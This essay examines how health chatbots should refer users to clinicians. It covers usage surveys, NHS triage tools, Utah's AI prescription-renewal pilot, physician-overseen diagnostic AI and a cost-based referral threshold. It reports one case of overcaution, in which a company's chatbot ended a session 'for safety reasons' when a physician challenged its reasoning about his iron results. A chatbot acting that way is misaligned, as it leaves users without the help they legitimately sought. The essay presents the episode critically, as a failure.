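# Designing health AI to refer people to clinicians rather than replace them

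## What people ask health chatbots, and how urgency is judged

A conversational health system is software that takes and answers health questions in ordinary language, and lets the user ask again, add detail or object. Most of these systems now run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. People ask them about laboratory results, drugs, insurance letters and symptoms. Those who ask about a symptom usually also want to know whether they need a doctor, and how soon. Health workers use the word triage for deciding how urgently a person needs care, and from whom.

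In an invented but ordinary case, a 44-year-old bookkeeper has a dull, pressing headache on both sides at the end of a working day. At nine that evening she asks a general chatbot whether it matters. The reply gives tension-type headache as the likely cause and recommends rest, water and paracetamol. Eight days later, after three more headaches, she asks almost the same question in a new conversation and gets almost the same answer. In the third week her husband remarks that she stares at screens all day. She repeats this to the chatbot, which also gives screens as a likely cause. In the fifth week, halfway through her fourth conversation, she mentions that the pain now comes on when she coughs.

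The first reply was a sensible reading of what she wrote. *Headaches in over 12s* (2012), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), describes tension-type headache as a mild or moderate pressing or tightening pain on both sides of the head that routine activity does not aggravate. The second and third conversations added almost nothing a clinician could use, except that the headache kept returning. The cough matters more, because NICE lists headache triggered by coughing among the features that should lead a clinician to evaluate the patient and consider further investigation or referral.

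Records of real use contain many questions like hers. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations worldwide with Microsoft's general chatbot, Copilot, from January 2026. General information was the largest category, at about 40%. Nearly one conversation in five was about the symptoms, test results or conditions of the user or someone close to them. The researchers treat that share as a lower bound, because many of the "general" questions were about particular treatments and diseases and may have been prompted by a personal worry. Among conversations about symptoms, 33% were about new or unexpected symptoms and 15% about recurring or long-term ones. One in seven questions about symptoms and conditions concerned another person, such as a child, a parent or a partner, so the person typing cannot always report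 how the symptom feels. A language model sorted the conversations using machine-written summaries, and the researchers could not see what anyone did afterwards.

The time she asked and the device she used are also typical. On phones, symptom questions were the second most common kind, and personal questions made up a larger share of Copilot's health traffic in the evening and at night than in the morning. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten of ChatGPT's healthcare conversations happen outside normal clinic hours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a clinic open 45 hours a week is closed for 73% of the week, so conversations spread evenly around the clock would produce about the same figure. The Copilot comparison is better evidence that people turn to chatbots with symptoms when clinics are closed.

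### Chatbots, health products and triage tools

The bookkeeper used a general chatbot, which can answer questions about her headache, her tax return or her holiday. ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's Gemini are all general chatbots. In their own usage counts, Microsoft reports more than 50 million consumer health questions a day across its products, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

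In 2026 the same companies began to offer dedicated health products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the first version on January 7, for a small group of early users. It was a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and fitness apps, and whatever the system remembered there stayed there. OpenAI opened the product to adults across the United States in July. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space. Users can now let ChatGPT draw on their connected health data in any conversation. Microsoft launched Copilot Health in March. Healthcare Dive reported that month that Amazon was extending a health chatbot from members of its One Medical clinics to all its American customers.

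OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT as a support for medical care, not a replacement, and does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* contains a similar warning, a few lines below an invitation to talk through "what your symptoms might mean". Users who accept that invitation will often get an opinion on how urgent their symptoms are, whatever the product's formal purpose.

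Health services, by contrast, build or buy tools specifically for triage. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, published in July 2026, describes one inside the NHS App, the patient app of England's public health service. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either directs the patient to a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care, or passes the details to clinicians, who set the priority. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and plans to offer it to every user of the app by April 2028. The University of Oxford describes a similar system, Intelligent Navigation, which conducts a short text chat and sends the practice's clinical team a summary that includes relevant parts of the patient's record. The bookkeeper's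 general chatbot isn't connected to a clinical team, so she has to act on any referral herself.

All of these differ from the older symptom checkers, which follow rules that clinicians wrote in advance. England's 111 service, the telephone line and website for urgent but not life-threatening problems, uses such a system. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes the order of questions in the telephone version. A call handler without clinical training first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking, fits and conditions that callers often recognise, such as a heart attack or stroke. If an answer is serious enough, an ambulance is sent and the questions stop. Otherwise the caller names the main or worst symptom, and each answer determines the next question until the system reaches an endpoint or the handler passes the call to a clinician. Because the questions about the most serious problems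 come first, a longer series of questions generally means a less serious problem.

The website uses the same algorithm. It covers about 120 topics, handles one symptom at a time and does not diagnose. The NHS also tells users that it cannot advise on conditions they already know they have. A chatbot has none of these restrictions. The bookkeeper can describe her headache, her poor sleep and her blood pressure tablets in one message and ask how they fit together. But she loses the fixed order of questions. If a rule-based pathway contains a question about coughing, everyone who reaches that point must answer it. With a chatbot, the cough comes up only if she thinks to mention it or one of the chatbot's questions happens to cover it. Clinicians can also inspect a written pathway line by line before anyone uses it, whereas a language model generates new questions and advice each time.

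### How many people ask, and why

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for information or advice about physical or mental health in the past year. More had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). In a second KFF (2026) poll, conducted in May and published in June, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

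Other surveys give different levels because they ask different questions. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a late 2025 survey by the polling company Gallup and the non-profit West Health, in which 25% of adults had ever used AI for health information or advice. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* found that 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes in October 2025, compared with 85% from health care providers. Eight months later, Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* gave a figure of 34%. The later Pew survey listed eight specific uses and counted anyone who recognised one, so the difference between the two Pew figures shouldn't be read as eight months of growth. KFF's two-year comparison is a safer measure of the rise.

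Many of these people want a lab result explained or a diet planned. Fewer use a chatbot to help decide whether to seek care, and survey estimates of their number are close. KFF found that 16% of adults had done so for physical health in the past year, and Pew found that 15% ever do. Among KFF's AI users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, which is about 13% of all adults. So roughly one American adult in seven has used a chatbot to help make the decision the bookkeeper faces. Gallup found that 59% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days did so to research before a visit, but this higher figure includes people who had already booked the appointment.

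Speed is the most common motive. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users called quick or immediate information a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up in private. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment was for 18%. Raynes and Maese report similar shares among recent users: 14% could not pay for a visit and 16% could not get access to a provider. In the same survey, 21% had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

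Young and poor users face these barriers more often. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 cited having no provider or no appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Yet Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health. The typical user, then, can probably reach a doctor and wants a faster answer. A minority has nowhere else to ask, and that minority is much larger among the young and the poor. Both groups may describe a headache in the same words, but advice to see a GP this week is useful only to people who can get and afford an appointment.

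### The vocabulary of urgency

Triage ends in a disposition, which NHS Pathways defines as the level of care a patient needs and the time frame for it. Services divide the range of dispositions in different ways, but four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Disposition | Advice to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | Manage it at home | A pressing headache after a long day that fades with rest |
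| Routine appointment | See a clinician in the coming days or weeks | Headaches on most days for two months, with no warning feature |
| Urgent appointment | See a clinician the same day or very soon | A new headache in a 70-year-old with a tender scalp and jaw pain on chewing, which may mean an inflamed artery that threatens sight |
| Emergency care | Go to an emergency department or call an ambulance now | A headache that reaches full force within five minutes |

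Under-triage means advising less urgent care than a case needs, such as telling the bookkeeper to rest and drink water after she has mentioned the cough. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than necessary, such as sending her to an emergency department on the first evening. A designer can nearly always reduce one error by accepting more of the other. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would never under-triage a headache, but users would soon stop believing it.

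A red flag is a symptom or fact that makes a dangerous cause likely enough to require prompt assessment. For headache, NICE's list includes worsening pain with fever, a new neurological deficit (such as weakness in one arm), a change in personality, a head injury within about the past three months, and a substantial change in the character of the headache. It also includes facts about the person. A new headache calls for more caution in someone who has a weak immune system or has had a type of cancer that spreads to the brain. Many people with a red flag turn out to have nothing dangerous. A red flag also doesn't always determine how soon someone should be seen. NICE lists headache triggered by coughing, for example, but gives no time frame for it, so a system that recognises the flag must still judge the urgency.

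Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove correct. If a well-calibrated chatbot tells a hundred people that their headaches are 90% likely to be tension-type, about ninety of them have tension-type headaches. The other ten or so have a different kind of headache, which could have a serious cause, so good calibration alone does not make a reply safe. Words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" also express confidence, but they are harder to check against a count of correct answers.

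A turn is one message and its reply, such as when the bookkeeper writes that the pain comes on when she coughs and the chatbot responds. A session is one whole conversation, so she had four sessions in five weeks. Persistent memory is information that the system stores in one session and uses in later ones. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says that conversations using the Health feature in the current version of ChatGPT can create such memories if the user has memory switched on, although the system does not create them directly from connected medical records. Copilot Health keeps a Health Profile of details that the user has asked it to save. Microsoft gives the example of a history of migraines, which the system takes into account when the user asks about a headache. That history is useful if a doctor diagnosed the migraines. A stored note that the bookkeeper "gets tension headaches" would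 be less reliable, because no clinician has examined her and the label came from the chatbot's first reply.

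## The difference between referring and substituting

When the bookkeeper writes that her headache now comes on when she coughs, somebody has to judge whether she needs an examination, a scan or nothing. The chatbot refers her if it directs her to a clinician who takes over that judgement. It substitutes for a clinician if its answer takes the place of the clinician's judgement, whether or not anyone intended it to. Judgement here means a conclusion about one person, such as what is causing her symptom, how soon a clinician should see her, or whether she should start or stop a treatment.

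A referral is complete only when a clinician takes on the case. "Consult a healthcare professional if you are concerned" doesn't specify whom to see or when. It also leaves the bookkeeper to decide whether her concern is justified, which is what she asked the chatbot. Even a precise referral is incomplete if her practice has no appointments for three weeks and she gives up. The chatbot's opinion is then the last one she has.

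Her message about the cough could draw several replies, which differ in who ends up judging the headache.

| Reply | What she might read | Who then judges her headache |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What a cough headache is, and why guidelines mention it | Nobody yet |
| Preparation | A list of dates, triggers and tablets to take to her GP | The GP, if she has an appointment |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss medical symptoms" | Nobody, and she has no next step |
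| Referral | "See your GP this week, and say that coughing brings on the pain" | The GP |
| Verdict | "These are still tension headaches" | The chatbot, unless she sees someone anyway |

A refusal can look like caution. In *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack*, Lazarus (2026), a 72-year-old psychiatrist with chronic kidney disease, describes asking a chatbot about blood tests that showed low iron stores. The chatbot is run by Doctronic, an American company that answers health questions for free. When he challenged the gaps in its reasoning, it ended the session "for safety reasons" and gave him the numbers for medical emergencies and emotional distress. He had neither problem, and the closing message contained nothing about his iron.

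### Why a disclaimer does not settle the matter

Whether an answer substitutes for a clinician depends on what the user does with it. Suppose two women with GP appointments read in a chatbot's answer that their headaches are probably tension-type. One keeps her appointment and the other cancels. The answer has replaced the GP only for the woman who cancelled. A transcript therefore can't show how often a system substitutes for clinicians. Its makers would have to learn what users did afterwards, which Microsoft's researchers could not see in the Copilot records.

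For the same reason, a company can't rule out substitution by denying it. Lazarus found that Doctronic invited users to describe their symptoms and receive a diagnosis and treatment plan, while stating elsewhere that it provided no medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. State officials reviewed a prescription service that Doctronic runs in Utah, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) criticises one clause in the company's terms that denies any doctor–patient relationship and another that rules out liability for malpractice. The officials reasoned that the service was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims, and they proposed deleting both clauses for prescription renewals. A disclaimer might still persuade some readers to keep their appointments, but only a study of readers could show that.

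### Four hard cases

Patients often see a laboratory result before anyone has discussed it with them. A chatbot that explains what the test measures and suggests questions for the doctor helps them prepare for the visit. The risk begins when it judges the patient's own result, especially if the judgment is reassuring. A chatbot judged Lazarus's result to be "early or mild iron deficiency anemia" without asking for his list of medicines or the laboratory's reference ranges. A patient who responds to such an answer by cancelling the appointment or starting iron tablets has let the chatbot take the doctor's place.

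A chatbot that contradicts a doctor may be right. Some of the Gallup respondents who turned to AI after a provider dismissed them may well have been ill. If a GP calls a lump harmless, a chatbot recommends a scan and the patient asks another doctor, a clinician still makes the decision. But if a chatbot tells a patient that her blood pressure tablets are unnecessary and she stops taking them, its advice has replaced her doctor's, probably on the basis of less information. A system therefore needs stronger grounds to advise less care than a doctor did, because patients often act on that advice without seeing another clinician, whereas advice to seek more care usually leads them to one.

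Suppose a man wakes at three in the morning with one calf swollen and painful, and his GP's surgery opens at eight. A blood clot is possible. The chatbot tells him to see someone that day, and to call an ambulance if he becomes breathless or has chest pain. This reply refers him for diagnosis, but it also includes a judgement, unchecked by any clinician, that he can safely wait five hours. Almost every referral short of an ambulance involves a judgement about how long the person can wait, so one reply can both refer and substitute. In England the man could phone 111 for that judgement too. Where no such line exists, he would have to decide alone if the chatbot refused to answer.

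For a person with no insurance, or with no clinician within a day's travel, the chatbot's answer may be the only judgement available. The answer then substitutes for a clinician's judgement, but that isn't necessarily wrong. It should be compared with what the person would otherwise have done, which may be nothing. A bare "see your doctor" would not inform them or help them get care. A better reply gives the most useful answer the facts allow and names any remaining route to care, such as a pharmacist, a free clinic or an emergency department. It also explains which changes in their condition would justify the cost or the journey. The same reply would be harder to defend if the user had insurance and a GP nearby.

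### The argument for referral

The general argument for referral has five premises: a chatbot cannot examine people, test them or follow them up; its users cannot spot its errors; a clinician is within reach; that clinician would judge the case better; and somebody must be accountable for the result. Each premise holds only in some situations.

A doctor can look into the bookkeeper's eyes for a swollen optic nerve, a possible sign of raised pressure in the skull, and can order a scan and act on the result, while a chatbot has only what she types. Yet much ordinary medicine also happens without an examination. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Most American states also let pharmacists issue an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Requiring an AI service to have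 full medical records would hold it to a standard that several conventional services do not meet.

The same memo contains much of the reply. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The memo concedes that records over time matter most in long-term illness, because kidney function, blood pressure or mood may have changed since the last prescription. A clinician who lacks a fact can also order a test for it. The premise is therefore strongest for a new or changing symptom and weaker for a stable condition that someone has recently checked.

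As a physician, Lazarus could list the questions that Doctronic's chatbot had failed to ask. Most users would have seen only a quick, courteous explanation. Patients can't spot their doctors' errors either, but other people see a doctor's work, such as the pharmacist who fills the prescription or the colleague who next opens the record, whereas nobody else reads a private chat. Users also affect the answer by what they leave out. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses a randomised trial in which a language model's accuracy dropped sharply once members of the public supplied the details. He attributes this partly to incomplete information and misread replies.

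Often, a clinician is not within reach. The Utah memo cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Delay can also cause harm. The memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of that problem to difficulty in getting a prescription.

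Someone who can't see a GP may still be able to reach a nurse line, a pharmacist or a video doctor, so a health AI should first suggest those. The case for substitution is strongest for people who can't reach any clinician. But a wrong answer is also riskier for them, because they have no later appointment where a clinician might notice the mistake.

The claim that a clinician would judge better has weakened the most. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports a peer-reviewed simulation study in which Microsoft's system made more accurate diagnoses than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs. Doctronic's staff compared their system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. According to the company's proposal to Utah, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of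 cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged Doctronic's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. Agreement with a clinician is weaker evidence than confirmed accuracy, since the system and the clinician may both be wrong. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a generalist will outperform a good system when both have the same well-assembled case.

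The bookkeeper's chatbot lacks a well-assembled case. Microsoft's system could choose tests within the simulation, but a general chatbot can't send her for a scan. A referral gives her access to both the scan and the doctor's opinion. If AI diagnoses better than doctors, that is a reason to use it where it can order tests and receive the results, but a much weaker reason for her not to see a doctor.

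A patient who just wants the right answer may not care about accountability, since a lawsuit comes only after the harm. The law could also make a company answerable instead of a doctor. Utah has moved some way in this direction. Its agreement with Doctronic preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms, and the officials behind the memo want to lift a cap that limits damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists physician licensure for AI among the models the state is considering, with a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. But the agreement also protects doctors who only serve as the named prescriber from professional discipline, so a doctor's name on a prescription doesn't guarantee that the doctor judged the case.

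The argument for referring people to a clinician is strong when a clinician is available and a symptom is new or has changed, such as a headache that comes on with coughing. It is much weaker when the task is to repeat a decision a clinician has already made, which is the kind of work developers have tried to automate first.

### An AI that takes the history and a physician who gives the advice

Google built the most cautious of three working arrangements. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, the company's medical chatbot, that questions patients but gives them no individual advice. The paper defines individual advice as a diagnosis tailored to the patient, or a recommendation, such as a drug, test or referral, tailored to the patient's needs.

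The consultation begins with a general history. When the system has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the history and lets the patient correct it. A second AI component checks each reply and can remove individual advice before the patient sees it. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient receives individual advice only after the physician has approved it. The physician doesn't have to be present during the chat and can review cases when time allows.

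The researchers tested this arrangement in 60 simulated text consultations with trained patient actors. They compared the guardrailed AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same ban on advice: one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and one of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries, and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after a physician's review were also better. Physicians spent less time reviewing AMIE's cases than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

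These results are weaker evidence about ordinary doctors than they might seem, because physicians don't usually take a history while withholding every opinion. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of constrained interview. The study is stronger evidence that the division of labour can work than that AMIE would outperform a doctor in a normal clinic.

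Two weaknesses matter for triage. The definition of individual advice includes referrals, so a strict guardrail would stop the AI from telling someone with a sudden, violent headache to go to hospital until a physician had opened the file. A real service would need an exception for emergencies. Also, one AI-written note that the researchers reproduce does not mention that the patient's next steps might require admission to hospital. A careful physician can add that, but a physician approving forty notes in a row may not, and then the AI's judgement has replaced the physician's even though the physician signed the note.

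### An AI service with clinicians on call

Doctronic's ordinary consumer service answers users first and offers them a physician afterward. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's own description of the service. Users chat for free, and by default anonymously, about a symptom or condition, and the service then offers a video visit with a licensed physician for $39. The company has physicians in all 50 states, including more than 100 in Utah, and had handled over 14 million chats by the time of its proposal.

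The physician on call is an advantage over a general chatbot. The bookkeeper could speak to a doctor about the cough within the hour instead of ringing her practice in the morning. Lazarus's chatbot offered a doctor in as little as 30 minutes. But the user has to choose the visit and pay for it, and by then the chatbot has already given an opinion. If that opinion sounds sufficient, or $39 is too much, the user is left with only the chatbot's free answer. Identical chats can therefore lead to referral for people who pay and substitution for people who don't.

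The offer also needs a clinical reason. The chatbot Lazarus used recommended a visit "given your symptoms", although he had described none. One session is weak evidence about millions of others, but a prompt that appears regardless of what the user says cannot help anyone tell an urgent problem from a trivial one. The company earns money when the user accepts, so its records of completed visits would not by themselves show that the referrals were necessary.

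### Autonomous prescription renewal in Utah

In Utah, Doctronic set out to let its AI make the decision itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the programme on January 6 as the first in the country in which a state lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The state waived some of its licensing rules to allow this. Under the agreement, a renewal goes through these steps:

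1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name, drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any tests due.
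5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. If they don't, a physician decides. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It works from a list of about 190 medicines for which a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment.

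Physician review shrinks in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company checks only a 10% sample in the middle stage. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the state that it objected to human review becoming occasional instead of continuous.

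In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disputed the premise that renewal is routine and called for the programme's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. The board had learned of the programme only after its launch. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, who gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The state declined to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that it was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. This is a good defence of the first stage, but not of the later ones.

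In the May memo, officials did accept part of the criticism. They proposed removing a drug for irregular heartbeat from the list, and requiring fixed questions about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots. A yes to any question would send the case to a physician. They also wanted current laboratory values on file for those three drugs, which is hard to reconcile with their assurance in the memo that the list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

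Fierce Healthcare reports the first five months of results, which come from a small sample. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations. Physicians thought 31% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds were overly cautious. The state reports in its slides for the board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

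This is encouraging, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on the facts its chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot never learned of a stomach ulcer, a physician who read the same history would approve the blood thinner too. Utah has begun an independent evaluation that may help. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit yet either. Seven months after launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the published figures cover only the fully supervised AI, not the autonomous version that caused the dispute.

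In October, Utah nonetheless approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of the systems, from Nolla Health, is allowed to write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The service has three stages of physician review. A renewal repeats a choice that a clinician made after assessing the patient, but a first prescription has no such choice behind it. Once physicians no longer review prescriptions beforehand, the AI's judgement may be the only one the patient gets before starting the drug.

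## Recognising a concern that exceeds safe scope

Utah's list of approved medicines could not by itself determine which renewals were safe, because the same medicine can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. A chatbot that accepts any question has the same problem with every symptom. A list of topics can't define the chatbot's safe scope, which is the set of situations in which its advice, without a clinician, should do no worse than a referral.

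Most lists of suitable topics would include headache, but a headache may need anything from rest to an ambulance. The bookkeeper's headache was within safe scope on the first evening and outside it five weeks later. Other complaints vary too. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, grouped the main complaints from 4,041 emergency department visits into broad families and found that recorded urgency varied widely within each one. A chatbot therefore needs a rule that takes account of the person, the facts so far and the help available.

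### Four triggers for referral

Four kinds of finding can put a concern outside safe scope.

| Trigger | What sets it off | In the bookkeeper's case |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A red flag | Coughing brings on the pain |
| Missing information | The user can't supply a fact that could change the urgency | She takes blood pressure tablets but has no recent reading |
| A need only a clinician can meet | The next step is an examination, a test or a prescription | Somebody has to look at her optic nerves |
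| Persistence | The complaint outlasts the expected course, keeps returning or gets worse | The headaches are still coming back in the fifth week |

A system should check each trigger separately, because one can apply when the other three don't. A healthy woman who wants a contraceptive pill is in no danger and can answer every question, but she still needs a prescriber. If a developer averaged the triggers into one score, several reassuring answers could outweigh a red flag.

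When information is missing, a chatbot should usually ask a question before it makes a referral. Zhu and colleagues point out that a triage nurse has no time to take a complete medical history and looks for the facts most relevant to urgency. A chatbot can choose its questions in the same way, postponing any question for which "yes" and "no" would lead to the same advice. It should make a referral when the answer matters and the user can't give it, as may happen when a daughter is typing on behalf of her father in another city.

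A symptom's persistence is evidence even when every episode looks the same. If a chatbot's first reply implies that a headache will settle with rest, water and paracetamol, that explanation becomes a little less satisfactory each time the headache returns. The chatbot should consider how long the symptom has lasted, not how often the user has asked about it. Asking six times in one night about the same bruise adds no information about the bruise, whereas a single message about an eight-week cough should trigger a referral at once.

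### The referral threshold

Red flags and persistent symptoms both raise the probability of a serious cause, and the system needs a threshold at which it refers someone.

Let p be the probability that a symptom has a serious cause that a clinician could find and treat. C_over is the cost of an unneeded referral, including the fee, the lost time, the worry and the appointment that another patient could have used. C_under is the extra harm when someone who needed a referral doesn't get one. Referring a person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and not referring them has an expected cost of p × C_under. Referral is the better choice when

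p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over,

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

The risk threshold for referral depends only on how many times worse a missed referral is than an unneeded one. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.1%. A 1% threshold means accepting up to 100 unneeded visits for each serious cause that a clinician finds.

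The rule adapts the method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which was written for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with C_under and H with C_over gives the formula used here.

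Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice. A developer might define p as the chance that a headache ends in a stroke, and then set C_under according to how often missed cases end in a stroke. The strokes would then be counted in both p and C_under. Defining p as the chance that a dangerous cause is already present avoids this.

Doctors have reportedly made little use of the threshold model, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they act on. One explanation is that people don't decide by average outcomes alone, and may give great weight to the regret they would feel after a mistake. This is a reason to doubt that any single threshold describes good practice. The formula is still useful in software because a developer who applies it has to state how many unneeded visits one missed case is worth, whereas an instruction to "err on the side of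 caution" leaves that number to the AI.

### Asking before referring

Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in the probability of disease for a doctor who can order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. A chatbot has a similar choice between answering, referring and asking another question.

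Suppose 1,000 people describe a headache that has a 2% chance of a serious cause. If missing a serious cause is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is 1%, so a system with no other information should refer them all. Now suppose the system can first ask about a red flag, and that 90% of people with a serious cause answer yes (the question's sensitivity) and 80% of people without one answer no (its specificity).

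| Answer | Serious cause | No serious cause | Chance of a serious cause | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 18 | 196 | 8.4% | Refer |
| No | 2 | 784 | 0.25% | Do not refer |

Referring all 1,000 people would produce a loss of 980 units, or 0.98 per person, and referring none would produce a loss of 2 per person. If the system asks first and refers only those who answer yes, the loss is 196 from unneeded visits and 200 from the two missed cases, for a total of 396, or about 0.40 per person. Asking one question spares 784 people a visit, but two people with a serious cause are not referred. The system should therefore still tell anyone who answers no which changes ought to bring them back.

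By the same arithmetic, the AI can skip the question when neither answer would change whether it refers the person. If the starting probability is below about 0.22%, even a yes leaves the person under the 1% threshold, and if it is above about 7.4%, even a no leaves them over it. The AI should immediately refer someone whose headache reached full force within a minute and leave the remaining questions to the clinician.

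These results depend heavily on how well people understand the question. If confusing wording cut the sensitivity to 60%, the system would miss eight of the 20 serious cases, and the total cost would rise to 996, slightly more than the cost of referring everyone. Developers may therefore overestimate a question's value in a chat if they take its sensitivity from clinic interviews, where a doctor can rephrase the question or notice a puzzled look.

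### Who sets the costs

Organisations could apply the formula correctly and reach different thresholds for the same headache, because it doesn't specify whose costs to count. A company worried about lawsuits may assign a very high cost to missed cases and ignore the cost of visits that other people pay for. A company that sells video consultations earns money from unneeded referrals. A health service with full clinics has to consider the patient who loses an appointment when someone else is referred.

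Some evaluators penalise both insufficient urgency and unnecessary referral. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, checks that replies to urgent cases use sufficiently urgent words, such as "immediately" or "call 120", China's ambulance number. It also checks that the model recommends care only on reasonable medical grounds and does not raise alarm over minor symptoms. A rubric like this prevents a model from scoring well by sending everyone to hospital, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each error.

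The harder case is a user who can't afford the visit. Suppose the fee would take a week's grocery money, so that an unneeded referral does 10 units of harm instead of 1. The threshold for referral rises to 10/110, or 9.1%. A woman who answered yes to the red-flag question has an 8.4% chance of a serious cause, so she now falls below it. If the chatbot followed the formula literally, it would refer a richer woman with the same symptoms but not this one.

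That may fairly describe her choice, but it is a poor reason to withhold the advice. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, and doubling that weight doubles the threshold. That weight is the patient's to decide, so a chatbot shouldn't guess it from her postcode or income. It can tell her that the symptom needs a doctor, roughly how likely a serious cause is and what the doctor would look for, and she can then decide whether the visit is worth the money. It can also look for a cheaper option, such as a free clinic that can examine her, which would bring C_over back down and lower the threshold.

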